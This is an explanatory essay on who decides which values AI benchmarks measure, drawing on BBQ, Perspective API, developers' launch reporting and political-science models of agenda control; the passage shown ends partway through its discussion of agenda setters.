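# Who decides which values AI benchmarks test: agenda control, nondecisions and framing in AI evaluation

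## How values get into AI tests, and who picks the tests

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule, used to compare AI models. The items are usually questions with expected answers, and the score is usually a single number, such as the share of questions a model gets right. Aspen Digital, a technology programme of the Aspen Institute, compares benchmarks to school tests in its primer *Benchmarks 101* (2025), and the similarity extends to teaching to the test.

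*The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, reduces benchmarking to three steps: researchers split their data into a training set and a test set, let competitors use the training set however they like, and rank the resulting models on the test set. A published ranking is called a leaderboard. *Paradigms of AI Evaluation* (Burden, Tešić and colleagues, 2025) traces the practice to the 1980s and gives the rationale that, if the test conditions stay constant, any difference between two scores should come from the models.

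An evaluation suite is the set of benchmarks a developer, index, regulator or buyer uses to judge a model. A company may run a large suite internally and show outsiders only a small part of it. When it releases a model, it normally publishes a short announcement with selected scores and a separate, longer system card (or model card) that reports the model's safety tests and abilities. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026), a review of one such card from the developer Anthropic, describes the card as more than 200 pages long.

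Aspen Digital points out that teams use benchmarks while defining a project's goals, whereas impact assessments and similar checks come after the system is built. Popular benchmarks also affect which research gets funding. One, on predicting protein structures, inspired AlphaFold, which greatly improved those predictions. Because of this influence, people can overlook values that no benchmark covers. Values here are things people care about in how AI behaves or is made, such as fairness, privacy, accuracy or low energy use. Without a benchmark for a value, developers have no score to improve and buyers have no score to compare.

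### Five choices behind one score

Nearly everyone in the field endorses equal treatment of social groups. Before this value can affect a decision about a model, people have to define it, write test items, choose a scoring rule, add the benchmark to a suite, and cite the result somewhere influential.

Researchers disagree about how to define fairness. Burden and colleagues describe it as the extent to which a system treats demographic groups differently, which suggests that a fair system treats them alike. Other researchers have built tests on nearly the opposite premise, that a good model distinguishes between groups when the context calls for it. Raman, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI*, find broad agreement that fairness depends on context. This is a problem for general-purpose models, which are used in many contexts,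 so they specify procedures for the companies that provide and deploy such models, without prescribing what a fair outcome is.

A test has construct validity, a notion from the social sciences, if it measures the concept it is meant to measure. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) adapt two checks for this in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*. Tests of the same concept should rank models in a similar order, and tests of different concepts should agree less. Neither check works well on a vague concept, because two tests of "bias" may disagree either because of bad measurement or because their makers meant different things by the word. The researchers who introduce a benchmark usually decide which concept it tests, and they often leave that concept vague. Standards bodies also define such terms, under their own rules.

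The test items then determine what the definition means in practice. *BBQ* (Parrish, Chen and colleagues, 2021) introduced the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering, which tests whether language models, the kind of AI that produces text, rely on stereotypes. Each item describes a scene with members of two social groups and offers three answers: one group, the other, or "cannot be determined". In an example from Desai and colleagues, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the question is who is strong. The scene doesn't include that information, so the correct answer is "cannot be determined". A second version of each scene adds the missing information, which makes one of the two people the correct answer.

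BBQ has 58,492 items. According to the counts in *Reinforcement Learning from Multi-role Debates as Feedback for Bias Mitigation in LLMs* (2024), 34,000 of them (58%) concern race, alone or in combination with gender or economic status. Religion has 1,200 and sexual orientation 864. A plain average over all items would therefore mostly measure racial stereotyping. The test was built around American contexts and has no category for caste, which matters to anyone who wants to use it in India. *EsBBQ and CaBBQ* (2025) introduces Spanish and Catalan versions because the original cannot directly measure bias in other languages and societies.

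The scoring rule can change the verdict even when the items stay the same. Parrish and colleagues use two measures. Accuracy is the share of correct answers. The bias score considers only answers that name one of the groups:

bias score = 2 × (answers that fit the stereotype ÷ answers that name a group) − 1

For ambiguous scenes, the result is multiplied by the model's error rate. *Ask LLMs Directly, "What shapes your bias?"* (2024) uses a scale from −1 to 1, where zero means no bias and a positive score means the answers lean towards the stereotype.

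Suppose two models each answer 80 of 100 ambiguous items correctly. If 15 of the first model's 20 errors fit the stereotype, its bias score is (2 × 15/20 − 1) × 0.2, or 0.1. If 10 of the second model's 20 errors fit it, its score is zero. Because the models have the same accuracy, a developer that publishes only accuracy omits this difference in bias.

The people who run a test also make choices, such as how to word the prompt, that can affect the final score, as Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* describes. For BBQ the effect is sometimes large. *In-Situ Behavioral Evaluation for LLM Fairness, Not Standardized-Test Scores* (2026) reports that the age-bias score of one model, Google's Gemma 2 (9B), ranged from 0.106 to 0.278 in ambiguous scenes across 22 combinations of prompts. Testers also decide whether to report results separately for each group. Aspen Digital recounts how several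 dermatology models scored highly on a standard collection of skin images, until researchers tried a benchmark that separates results by skin tone and found significantly worse performance on darker skin.

A finished benchmark has little effect until someone adds it to a suite, and more people get a say at this stage. Liang, Bommasani and colleagues (2022), in *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models*, included BBQ in HELM, a broad academic comparison of models. The British government's evaluation library also offers it (Inspect Evals, *BBQ*). The research group Epoch AI runs benchmarks and collates scores for the public. Industry consortia such as MLCommons also assemble suites, and every large developer has its own.

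Most benchmarks are never widely adopted. *Devising ML Metrics*, a guide from the American nonprofit Center for AI Safety, explains that this is because success depends on many properties at once, including ease of use, low cost and resistance to gaming. BBQ is public and multiple-choice, and a computer can mark it. These features have probably helped it as much as any agreement about what fairness means.

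Finally, someone must cite the result. A developer can report a score in the launch announcement or the system card, or leave it out. A buyer can write a minimum score into a contract. Legislators can attach duties to evaluation in general, as the European Union did in its AI Act. Burden and colleagues cite two of the Act's articles. Article 51 puts a general-purpose model in a stricter class if evaluation shows "high impact capabilities", and Article 55 then requires the provider to evaluate the model for systemic risks. Neither article names a benchmark, so whoever works out the technical details chooses the tests.

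### What developers show at a launch

The most thorough evidence on that final choice comes from *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026), which recorded every benchmark named in the announcements of 139 model releases in 2025. The releases came from 11 developers: Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, xAI, Mistral, the Allen Institute for AI, and the Chinese developers Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek and Z.ai. Of these announcements, 112 named at least one benchmark, and together they named 231 different ones.

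Developers' choices of benchmarks overlapped little. Of the benchmarks, 146 (63.2%) appeared in only one developer's releases, and 89 (38.5%) appeared in only one release. The most popular, a set of problems from the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition, appeared in 46.8% of the releases analysed, and the fifteenth most popular in 16%. Readers who want to compare two models from their announcements will often find no test in common.

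Baack and colleagues read this as a sign that benchmarks have become narrative devices, chosen to tell a story of progress. That is plausible, but some of the scatter arises because their sample covers models that produce text, code, images, audio or video, and these need different tests. Some also arises because new benchmarks appear quickly. In 2025, 71.9% of the benchmarks in use were at most about three years old.

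Baack and colleagues' evidence on how developers label benchmarks is harder to dismiss. LiveCodeBench's makers describe it as a programming test, but only 53.7% of the releases that cited it presented it as one. DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai filed it under reasoning in some releases, xAI moved it from "Coding" to "Cost-efficient Intelligence", and Alibaba at one point labelled it "text". GPQA Diamond is a set of very hard science questions. Its makers wanted material for experiments on how people can supervise systems whose answers they struggle to check, but developers now cite it as evidence of what a model can do. Baack and colleagues class it as a general knowledge benchmark, although 90% of its questions are on chemistry and physics. A company that cites a benchmark score can therefore redefine the concept that the benchmark's makers set out to measure.

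Companies increasingly write the tests as well. Of the people who created the 231 benchmarks, 43.9% were affiliated with industry, 39.0% with academia and 0.4% with government. For benchmarks published in 2025, the industry share was 49.3% and the academic share 33.0%. In 36 cases, a developer cited a benchmark it had wholly or partly created, so the same organisation sometimes makes all five choices. These figures do not establish bad faith, since a developer may well be the only organisation with the money or data to build a particular test.

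None of the 231 benchmarks tests for bias. Baack and colleagues also say that none tests for safety or potential harms in general, which is a little too strong, since their own classification includes two benchmarks on the accuracy and safety of health advice. They deliberately left out system cards, so the finding on bias covers only the benchmarks developers advertise, and developers may test for bias without advertising it.

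### How recent releases test for bias

The system cards fill part of the gap. OpenAI reported a BBQ result for GPT-5 in August 2025, within the year that Baack and colleagues studied, but they did not count it because it appeared in the model's safety documentation. Desai and colleagues checked 11 commercial releases from April 2025 to March 2026 against their own collection of 56 benchmarks and found BBQ in three. It was the only bias benchmark for GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, and one of two for Claude Opus 4.6.

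Desai and colleagues conclude that BBQ is often the only bias test in recent releases. That conclusion rests on two releases out of three, from two companies, and the other eight may have used bias tests outside the collection. Anthropic's system card of June 2026 also fits this conclusion. It lists three evaluations under "bias and integrity": political even-handedness, BBQ and election integrity. Only BBQ, judging by its title, concerns stereotypes about social groups. Meanwhile, developers have been reporting less on social impact.

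One good test could be enough for a field, so it matters what BBQ measures. Desai and colleagues ran 53 models on the 56 benchmarks, dropped eight benchmarks that gave unreliable rankings, and compared how the remaining 48 ranked the models. Rankings by BBQ accuracy correlated more strongly with rankings on reasoning tests than with those on other bias tests. The average gap in correlation was 0.15 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.23), and it appeared in both older and newer models.

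A model that answers "John" to the gym question may be following a stereotype, or it may have missed that the text gives no answer. As models get better at reading, the second kind of error becomes rarer and accuracy rises, whether or not the model still relies on stereotypes. In 2021 Parrish and colleagues found no model above 67.5% accuracy on ambiguous scenes. A developer that reports a much higher figure today has shown improvement, but not necessarily in fairness.

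The finding applies only to accuracy, the more commonly reported of BBQ's two measures, and not to the bias score. Desai and colleagues did not control for general ability, which may raise a model's results on many tests together. They also caution that bias may be several things at once, in which case weak agreement between tests would not prove that the tests are badly made.

A model's ranking on gender bias depends heavily on whose test the developer picks. Model rankings on different bias benchmarks often had a correlation near or below zero. Gender and race scores from the same benchmark agreed far more closely than gender scores from different benchmarks.

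### The question of power

Somebody has to make these choices, and each one leaves something out. A value missing from the suites that influence decisions has been excluded, whatever the cause. Testing for it may be too expensive, or nobody may have managed to define the concept. Companies may choose tests out of habit, as when one runs BBQ because its rivals do. A company may also prefer that nobody run a test on which it would do badly. An outsider may not be able to tell these causes apart.

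Some participants openly seek influence. The Center for AI Safety advises that people who want to steer the field must define its metrics. Aspen Digital observes that AI researchers' goals, not the public's, have historically driven how benchmarks are developed and adopted. But influence comes in different kinds. BBQ's creators shaped what Anthropic reports about bias, but they cannot compel anyone to use their test, and a rival team can publish a better one. A developer that decides which scores the public sees has more influence, and a regulator that writes a test into a rule has more still. People affected by the results, such as a job applicant whose CV a model sorts, usually have no part in any of the five choices. When is choosing the tests a form of power over other people, and when is it only the selection that any measurement requires?

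## The argument that choosing benchmarks is political power

The case for calling this choice a form of power rests on four premises:

1. Attention is scarce. Anyone can publish a benchmark, but few benchmarks enter the suites that people use to make decisions.
2. Entering such a suite changes what developers build, and what buyers and regulators believe about a model.
3. People reasonably disagree about which values the suites should cover, and technical skill does not settle the disagreement.
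4. The people who choose are few, and they do not answer to most of the people whom the choice affects.

The argument needs all four premises. If attention were plentiful, anyone who thought a value was missing could fix that by publishing a benchmark for it. If tests changed neither models nor opinions, outsiders would have no reason to care who chose them. If expertise alone could settle the choice, choosing a benchmark would be a technical decision, like choosing a thermometer. And if the choosers answered to the people affected, they would still have power, but it would be the ordinary kind that voters delegate to officials.

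Koch, Denton and colleagues (2021) come close to this conclusion in *Reduced, Reused and Recycled*. They write that benchmarking gives a small number of elite institutions a way to shape the field's research agenda and values, but say that proving this was beyond the scope of their study.

### More benchmarks than places

The scarcity premise resembles an argument in political science. In *The Politics of Agenda-Building*, Cobb and Elder (1971) complained that their colleagues studied who influences decisions but neglected who influences which alternatives are considered. They quote the political scientist Robert Dahl, who guessed that the magazine publisher Henry Luce had a thousand or ten thousand times more control than Dahl did over the alternatives in a national election.

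Their theory distinguishes the systemic agenda, the issues that the public widely thinks deserve attention, from the institutional agenda, the issues that a decision-making body has taken up. An issue can stay on the systemic agenda for years without reaching the institutional one.

Publishing an AI benchmark puts the value it tests on something like the systemic agenda. The closest thing to an institutional agenda is the set of benchmark suites that influence decisions. Bias has reached the first agenda more often than the second. In *Emergent evaluation hubs in a decentralizing large language model ecosystem*, Cebrian, Kito and Castro Fernandez (2025) examined 134 openly available benchmarks from a public registry in June 2025 and counted 13 on fairness or bias and four on toxicity. No developer cited a bias benchmark in the 2025 launch announcements that Baack and colleagues studied.

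The comparison with politics is limited because a legislature has one docket and limited hours, whereas AI has many benchmark suites, and a suite can be long. Orr and Kang note in *AI as a Sport* (2024) that Google tested its first Gemini models on more than 50 benchmarks. Readers' attention is the main constraint, though the money and staff to run the tests are also limited. Places are therefore much scarcer in the short list of scores that outsiders see than in a developer's internal suite.

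The best historical evidence for scarcity comes from Koch and colleagues, who analysed how machine learning papers used datasets between 2015 and 2020. They measured concentration with the Gini coefficient, a common measure of income inequality. Zero means that researchers on a task use all its datasets equally, and one means that they all use the same dataset. By 2020 the median task had a coefficient of 0.60. After adjusting for the size and age of each research community, Koch and colleagues estimated that the coefficient rose by 0.113 over the five years.

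Researchers had built many datasets for their own tasks but mostly used more familiar ones from other tasks. In the median community, researchers had created 62.5% of the datasets in use specifically for their own task, yet 57.8% of the time they used borrowed datasets. *DataFinder* (2023) reports a similar habit. In every field it covered, more than half of the papers that used a public dataset used at least one of the five most popular.

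These findings apply only partly to today's suites, because the counts include training datasets as well as test datasets and the pattern was weaker for language, the main domain of current models. In the median language community, researchers borrowed datasets only 27.4% of the time, and whether concentration rose at all depended on the statistical model. Koch and colleagues also note that some concentration is healthy, because a field has to concentrate on a benchmark for a while to learn whether it is any good. Places for benchmarks are therefore scarce, but this scarcity can arise without anyone deliberately keeping benchmarks out.

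### How one toxicity score became the standard

The effect of tests on what developers build is harder to establish. An instructive case is Perspective API, a free online service that Google's subsidiary Jigsaw launched in 2017. It scores short texts for toxicity from 0 to 1. Jigsaw defined a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make people leave a discussion. Lucy Vasserman of Jigsaw told Tech Brew (2023) that the company had been thinking about "people talking to each other", and that people began using Perspective on generative models later.

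Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) used Perspective to build *RealToxicityPrompts*, a benchmark for language models. They collected 100,000 sentences from web pages that Reddit users had linked to, with equal numbers from each quarter of Perspective's scale, and cut each sentence in half. A model receives the first half and writes 25 continuations. Perspective scores them, and the test records the highest score and whether any reached 0.5. Even when the opening was harmless, GPT-3 wrote at least one toxic continuation half of the time.

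They used Perspective because their project involved at least 80 gigabytes of text, too much for people to read. They reported that it overestimated toxicity in African American English and in sentences that merely mention a minority, such as "I'm a gay man". They also compared it with their own judgement on two samples of 100 texts. It agreed with them 88% of the time on text from the web, but only 80% on text written by GPT-2, which is the kind of text the benchmark was for.

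Other developers then copied the method. *GLaM* (2021), a paper on a Google language model, introduces its use of Perspective with the words "Like the previous studies". Liang and colleagues built Perspective into HELM. In *Bye Bye Perspective API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) found 241 papers that use or study the service. Researchers used it to evaluate language models in 61 of these papers and to remove text from training data in 29.

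Researchers adopted Jigsaw's toxicity tool because it was free, fast and easy to use, and carried Google's name. No committee ever compared definitions of toxicity and chose Jigsaw's. Once enough studies relied on the tool, researchers who switched to a better one could no longer compare their results with those of other studies.

The benchmark gave researchers a score to optimise, and they were able to improve it. When Gehman and colleagues trained GPT-2 further on non-toxic text, the share of harmless prompts that led to at least one toxic continuation fell from 48% to 23%. Blocking a list of bad words only reduced it to 43%.

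Outside such experiments, Google and DeepMind have reported removing text that Perspective flags from their training data. According to Hartmann and colleagues, this filtering removes disproportionate amounts of African American English, LGBTQ content and slurs that the targeted groups have reclaimed, and leaves models worse at understanding those communities. Perspective then scores the finished models, but its scores cannot show what the filter removed.

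This is good evidence that a measuring tool can influence what developers build, but weaker evidence that the *benchmark* did, because developers had commercial reasons to avoid abusive output and some would have filtered their data without RealToxicityPrompts. However, a general wish for polite models does not explain why the filters removed these particular kinds of text. They did so because of errors in the tool that developers had adopted.

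Jigsaw could also change the standard on its own. It had good reason to retrain Perspective from time to time, since slurs and coded language change, but it gave researchers no way to keep using an older version. Hartmann and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which Pozzobon and colleagues rescored RealToxicityPrompts with a later version. About 10,000 prompts changed from toxic to non-toxic and 232 changed from non-toxic to toxic, so the total number of toxic prompts fell by 49%. The ranking of the 37 models in HELM's toxicity test also changed, although the models were the same.

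According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, the service will run until 31 December 2026, and the company will not help directly with migration. After that date, nobody will be able to reproduce the scores.

### Tests that people gamed or ignored

A developer can raise a model's benchmark score without improving what the benchmark is supposed to measure. Orr and Kang describe a common training dataset that contained test examples from GLUE, a well-known language benchmark, so models could do well because they had already seen the answers. Such a test still influences what developers do, but it doesn't advance the value it was meant to promote.

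Netflix is the best example of a company ignoring a test, in this case one it had set itself. In 2006 it offered $1 million to anyone who could predict customers' film ratings 10% more accurately than its existing system. About 40,000 teams entered. The winners reached the target in 2009 with a combination of 104 algorithms, but Netflix never used it because the extra accuracy did not seem worth the engineering work. By then the company had also begun streaming films, and cared more about what people watched than how they rated it. The test therefore directed years of work by thousands of people but had little effect on the product.

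A separate question is whether tests change what buyers and regulators believe. Orr and Kang give one persuasive historical case. American government funders lost faith in AI research in the 1970s after years of inflated promises. In 1986 Charles Wayne, a manager at the defence research agency DARPA, began a programme in which a government standards institute, now called NIST, tested every funded system on the same data. Funders no longer had to take researchers' word for their progress, and money returned. Some laboratories joined the tests without receiving any funding.

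The evidence is much thinner for today's buyers and regulators. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) argues that regulation in Europe, Britain and the United States has come to depend on benchmark results being valid. It names the regimes but does not trace any decision to a particular score. Scores probably affect buyers, since companies advertise them so prominently, but the size of that effect is unknown.

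### What skill can and cannot settle

Much of the work of making a benchmark really is technical. Esposito and Zhang offer a formula that helps to separate this part from the rest. They write a benchmark's validity, B, as a sum over its items:

B = Σ ωⱼ × φ(θⱼ − c) × (1 − zⱼ)

Here θⱼ is the difficulty of item j and c is the ability of the best current models. The function φ is highest when the two match, because an item that every model passes, or every model fails, does not help rank them. The term zⱼ runs from 0 to 1 and grows as the item leaks into training data or developers learn to prepare for it. The last term, ωⱼ, is the item's weight.

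Experts can estimate a test's difficulty and look for leaks, but they cannot work out in the same way how much weight it should get. Suppose one model gets 90% on programming and 60% on privacy, and another gets 75% and 80%. With equal weights, the second model wins by 77.5 to 75. With privacy left out, the first wins by 90 to 75. Somebody has to decide how much privacy should count, and leaving it out amounts to deciding on a weight of zero.

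Esposito and Zhang treat leaving items out as a special case of changing the weights, and think it is the more common way for a company to tilt a benchmark. They derive that the more money or regulation depends on the score, the more a company gains from influencing the benchmark's design. This follows from their assumptions and is plausible, but they do not document a company influencing a benchmark's design.

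Facts are relevant to the choice of values, and they sometimes count against a definition. Jigsaw assumed that toxic comments drive people away. Hartmann and colleagues cite an experiment in which removing toxic posts from people's social media feeds reduced the time they spent there, which suggests that such posts can also keep people reading. Jigsaw could learn from a better study whether its definition describes how people behave, but not whether a model should lose marks for using a reclaimed slur or for being rude to somebody who deserves it.

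Technical skill therefore does not settle which values a benchmark suite covers or how much each one counts, though it does settle whether a given test measures those values well. Both critics and defenders of benchmarks sometimes confuse these two questions.

### How few choosers there are, and whom they answer to

Koch and colleagues traced more than half of 43,140 uses of datasets to twelve institutions, most of them Western. Four of the eight datasets that dominated face recognition research were funded exclusively by corporations, the American military or the Chinese government. One of the four, MS-Celeb-1M, was later withdrawn in a privacy controversy.

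Cebrian and colleagues looked for the same pattern in tests of language models. They gave each benchmark an authority score based on its academic citations and its popularity among programmers on GitHub, then divided the score among its authors' institutions. The leading institution received about 31% of all authority, and the top three received nearly half. By comparison, the most prolific maker of models produced only about 17% of the models. Authors in the United States, China and Britain produced 83% of the benchmarks.

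These figures are less certain than their precision suggests. Cebrian and colleagues used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to identify where authors worked, and did not reconcile different names for the same institution. They also give the Gini coefficient of institutional authority as 0.89 in the text but 0.675 in a table.

The 31% share has a similar problem, because it conflicts with the Herfindahl index they report for institutions. This standard measure of concentration adds up the squares of all the shares. A 31% share would contribute 0.096 by itself, but the reported index is only 0.042, which would put the largest share at no more than about 20%. Influence is probably concentrated, but it is unclear how much.

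A more basic difficulty is that both studies count the people who make benchmarks, while the argument about power concerns the people who select them. The two groups can differ a great deal. When Cebrian and colleagues compared their 20 most authoritative benchmarks with the core tests in HELM, only three appeared on both lists. Esposito and Zhang assert that a few bodies produce most of the suites that people use for serious comparison, but they offer no data on this.

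They do give a reason to expect it. As models improve, only very hard items still separate them, and few people can write such items. In pay data from micro1, a company that supplies experts for AI training and evaluation, the hardest quarter of tasks carried a premium about 28 percentage points higher than the easiest quarter. This shows that companies pay more for scarce expertise, but not who runs the suites. Micro1 is also not a neutral source on the value of its own workers.

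The choosers of any single suite are easy to count, though. One company decides which scores go into its launch announcement, and one team decides what HELM contains.

The accountability half of the premise is better supported. Cobb and Elder use the sociologist William Gamson's phrase "stable unrepresentation" for a situation in which many citizens remain outside the competition among groups for influence, and the normal working of the system adds to the power of groups that already have it. Speakers of African American English were in roughly this position with Perspective. They had no say in what it counted as toxic, and its errors could affect them through any model whose developer used it as a filter.

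Yet most scientists are not accountable to the people their work affects, and few people would call every choice of research topic an exercise of political power. The lack of accountability matters much more when the people affected, or those who act for them, have no other test to use.

### The defence of open competition

Defenders of benchmarks can reply that AI has one of the most open systems of judgement in science. Koch and colleagues make much of this case, although they are critics. Rich institutions pay for a dataset and everyone else can use it. A single agreed measure lets a newcomer show that a method works without first winning over senior researchers, and it provides results faster than peer review could.

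An early example gives this some support. In the early 1960s, several American laboratories were building systems to read handwriting, and each lab tested its own. Two researchers at Bell Labs, Highleyman and Kamentsky, collected 1,800 handwritten characters from 50 people and ran other teams' methods on them. One method, which its inventors had reported as 78.4% accurate, scored 19.6% on the Bell Labs data. Orr and Kang tell this story partly to show how arbitrary standards can be, since Highleyman called the dataset incomplete and temporary. But it also shows that a shared test reduced the power of people who had been evaluating their own systems.

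Defenders can add that nobody controls the supply of tests. Developers' announcements in 2025 had few benchmarks in common, and people keep publishing new ones. Cebrian and colleagues simulated a field in which popular benchmarks attract more use and overused ones gradually lose their appeal. When nobody published new benchmarks, a single one came to dominate. Even a low rate of new releases prevented this, whereas stronger penalties for overuse made little difference.

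I think the defenders' best point is that good measurement has to come before wide coverage. Researchers included toxicity early, but the instrument they used, Perspective, gave an abusive Hindi word a score of 0.10 and the same insult in English 0.97. It also marked down some of the groups it was supposed to protect. A suite with no toxicity test might have served those groups better. Demanding a benchmark for every value risks repeating this failure many times.

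These points can be answered, though some answers are stronger than others. Contestants can enter the competition, but they usually can't change its rules. Forty thousand teams could compete for the Netflix Prize, but Netflix decided that success meant predicting ratings accurately. The simulation leaves this problem out, because everyone in it chooses freely among all existing benchmarks and no suite has an owner who could refuse a new one. A large and varied supply of tests weakens the makers of any particular test, but it also gives developers more freedom to pick the scores that suit them.

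The point about measurement is harder to answer, because it does justify waiting to add a value that nobody can yet measure well. But someone must first decide which values deserve the money and effort that would make them measurable, and the point about measurement does not settle that choice. A field that waits for good measurement before it takes a value seriously will tend to favour values that were already easy to measure.

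### Which suites the argument fits

The argument fits some suites much better than others. Three of its premises hold fairly well for a launch announcement, which has room for few benchmarks, reflects contestable priorities in its selection, and is controlled by one company. The premise about the selection's effect is doubtful, because a value missing from the announcement may still appear in the system card or in internal tests. The company's power is therefore mainly over what casual readers believe.

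Internal suites probably have the most direct effect on what developers build, since engineers use them while a model is in training. Outsiders can rarely see them, so the argument is plausible here but largely untested. By contrast, anyone can inspect public comparisons such as HELM, and a rival team can assemble a different one, so "influence" is a better word for them than "power".

Switching to a rival suite doesn't give researchers an independent check if both suites rely on the same instrument. A researcher who distrusted HELM's toxicity ranking and turned to RealToxicityPrompts would still have relied on Jigsaw's Perspective API. Jigsaw had control over both, although it had not set out to govern how anyone tested language models. Some theorists would call the result structural injustice, a harm that arises from many people's ordinary choices and that no single person or group is to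 blame for.

A benchmark suite should affect developers most when a regulator or a large buyer makes it compulsory, because a company that ignores it loses its market or its contract. But a public regulator answers to a government and, through it, to voters, whereas Jigsaw and the HELM team did not. The premise that those who choose benchmarks are unaccountable is therefore weakest for compulsory tests, unless the regulator leaves the choice of tests to a body that the public cannot hold to account.

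## Agenda control: how the choice of options and defaults decides the result

A committee chair who needs a majority for every proposal can still shape most results by choosing what the members vote on, in what order, and what happens if they vote no. Political scientists call this agenda control, and they have modelled in some detail how much the person who holds it, the agenda setter, can gain. A compulsory test and a public ranking differ greatly in how well they meet the conditions of these models.

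### One offer and a default

Thomas Romer and Howard Rosenthal built the best-known model of agenda control in the late 1970s to explain public budgets. In their model, an official who wants the largest possible budget proposes a figure, and voters accept or reject it. If they reject it, the budget falls back to a known level, called the default or reversion point.

The same logic applies when a buyer and a developer negotiate over an evaluation suite. Suppose the buyer wants 50% of the suite to test social impacts, such as equal treatment of customers, and the developer wants 10%. The developer makes one final offer, and the buyer accepts it if it is at least as close to 50% as the default is.

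If the talks fail, the buyer may have to rely on the developer's usual tests, which include nothing on social impacts. The default share is then 0%. The buyer finds any share from 0% to 100% at least as good as this default, so the developer offers 10% and the buyer accepts. Now suppose the default is instead a public suite that gives social impacts 40%. The buyer then accepts only shares from 40% to 60%, so the developer offers 40%. The new default raises the share from 10% to 40%, although neither side's preferences have changed.

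For any default, the result is the larger of 10 and 50 − |50 − default|:

| Default | Offers the buyer accepts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0–100% | 10% |
| 25% | 25–75% | 25% |
| 40% | 40–60% | 40% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 80% | 20–80% | 20% |

A public suite can therefore help a buyer who never runs it, but it can also be too ambitious. If it devotes 80% to social impacts, the buyer dislikes it as much as a suite with 20%, so the developer can offer 20% and the buyer will accept it. In *Democratic Policy Making with Real-Time Agenda Setting* (2002), Bernheim, Rangel and Rayo state the general rule that the proposer does better when most voters like the status quo less.

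Rosenthal (1990), in *The Setter Model*, concedes that the model puts "enormous, restrictive structure" on politics. The example assumes that only one developer makes an offer, that it makes only one, that the buyer cannot amend it, and that the developer knows exactly what the buyer wants. A developer who guesses wrong may offer too little and lose the deal. If the buyer could amend the offer and have the last word, the result would be 50% whatever the default.

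The example also assumes that the buyer's preferences are symmetric, so the buyer dislikes 40% and 60% equally. If the buyer minded a shortfall twice as much as an excess, only the last row of the table would change, from 20% to 35%. The other rows would stay the same because, for defaults between 10% and 50%, the lowest share that the buyer will accept is the default itself.

### Keeping an option off the table

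Some people cannot make a final offer but can stop others from considering an option, a power called gatekeeping or negative agenda control. Suppose the developer decides only whether the two sides discuss the suite, and any discussion would end at the buyer's 50%. If the default is 0%, the developer prefers no discussion, because 0% is closer to its own 10% than 50% is. A gatekeeper can protect the default but cannot propose a better one, so the buyer gets nothing on social impacts, which is worse for the buyer than the 10% that a final offer would have produced.

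Gary Cox and Mathew McCubbins applied this idea to the US House of Representatives in *Setting the Agenda*. According to student notes on Wikisum, they argue that the majority party works like a cartel. Its senior members hold the offices that decide which bills reach the floor, and they do not push bills that most of their party opposes, even if those bills would pass.

Cox and McCubbins examined final votes on House bills from 1877 to 1998. After new rules in the late nineteenth century gave the majority more control over the floor, more than 80% of the bills that reached a final vote in a typical Congress proposed to move policy towards the majority party. This share alone is weak evidence of agenda control, because a majority party would probably bring forward mostly its own bills even if it couldn't block others. The abrupt rise in the share when the rules changed is better evidence.

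The curator of a benchmark suite can act as a gatekeeper by refusing to add a proposed test. The effect is greatest when users have no other suite, because the refusal then leaves the only default unchanged.

### Several votes in a row

In 1976 the political scientist Richard McKelvey proved that an agenda setter who can call a series of votes may be able to reach almost any result. *Limits on Agenda Control in Spatial Voting Games* (Feld, Grofman and Miller, 1989) explains the theorem and its weak points.

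Suppose three people decide how much of a suite should test privacy and how much should test fairness. Rosa wants 20% for each. Tom wants 50% for privacy and 20% for fairness, and Uma wants the reverse. If we draw these wishes as points on a chart, with privacy on one axis and fairness on the other, each member votes for whichever suite is closer to their own point. The current suite gives 30% to each value. The chair calls three votes:

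| Vote | Current suite (privacy / fairness) | Proposal | In favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% / 30% | 39% / 39% | Tom, Uma |
| 2 | 39% / 39% | 39% / 2% | Rosa, Tom |
| 3 | 39% / 2% | 0% / 5% | Rosa, Uma |

Every proposal wins by two votes to one. The committee ends up with no privacy tests and almost no fairness tests, although all three members wanted at least 20% for each and would rather have kept the original suite.

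The chair succeeds by using a different majority in each vote. McKelvey showed that this is possible whenever a group decides on two or more issues at once, unless some option can survive a majority vote against every other option. Such an option rarely exists.

Feld and colleagues list three conditions for the chair to control the result: the chair must know what everybody wants, the members must not look ahead, and they must vote for even tiny improvements. In the first vote above, the distance between the suite and Tom's ideal falls only from 22.4 to 22.0 points. If Tom had been indifferent to such a small gain, he could have stopped the whole sequence.

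The order of voting matters even more. British and American parliamentary procedure normally puts the status quo last, so the final proposal must beat it directly. In the example, the suite with 0% and 5% would lose that vote three to zero. The chair can then do no better than make one take-it-or-leave-it offer, as in Romer and Rosenthal's model.

Feld and colleagues also measure how far a chair can go. They consider every line that divides the members so that no more than half lie on either side of it. The smallest circle that touches all these lines is the "yolk", and its centre is roughly the middle of the group's opinion. If the yolk has radius r and the current option lies at distance d from its centre, then k votes can move the result no further from the centre than

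d + 2kr

In the example, r is about 8.8 and d about 1.7, so the chair can move the result at most 36.9 from the centre in two votes. The final suite is 37.3 from the centre, so the chair needs three. When members' opinions balance around a single point, r is zero and the chair cannot move the result away from the centre. Feld and colleagues expect the yolk to be small compared with the spread of opinion when there are many voters. Small committees are therefore easier to manipulate than large electorates, and small teams design most evaluation suites.

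### A chair who can change plans

Kenneth Shepsle and Barry Weingast showed in 1984 that voters who look ahead limit the chair's control over the result if the chair has to fix the list of proposals in advance. But in practice, many chairs choose the next proposal after seeing the last vote.

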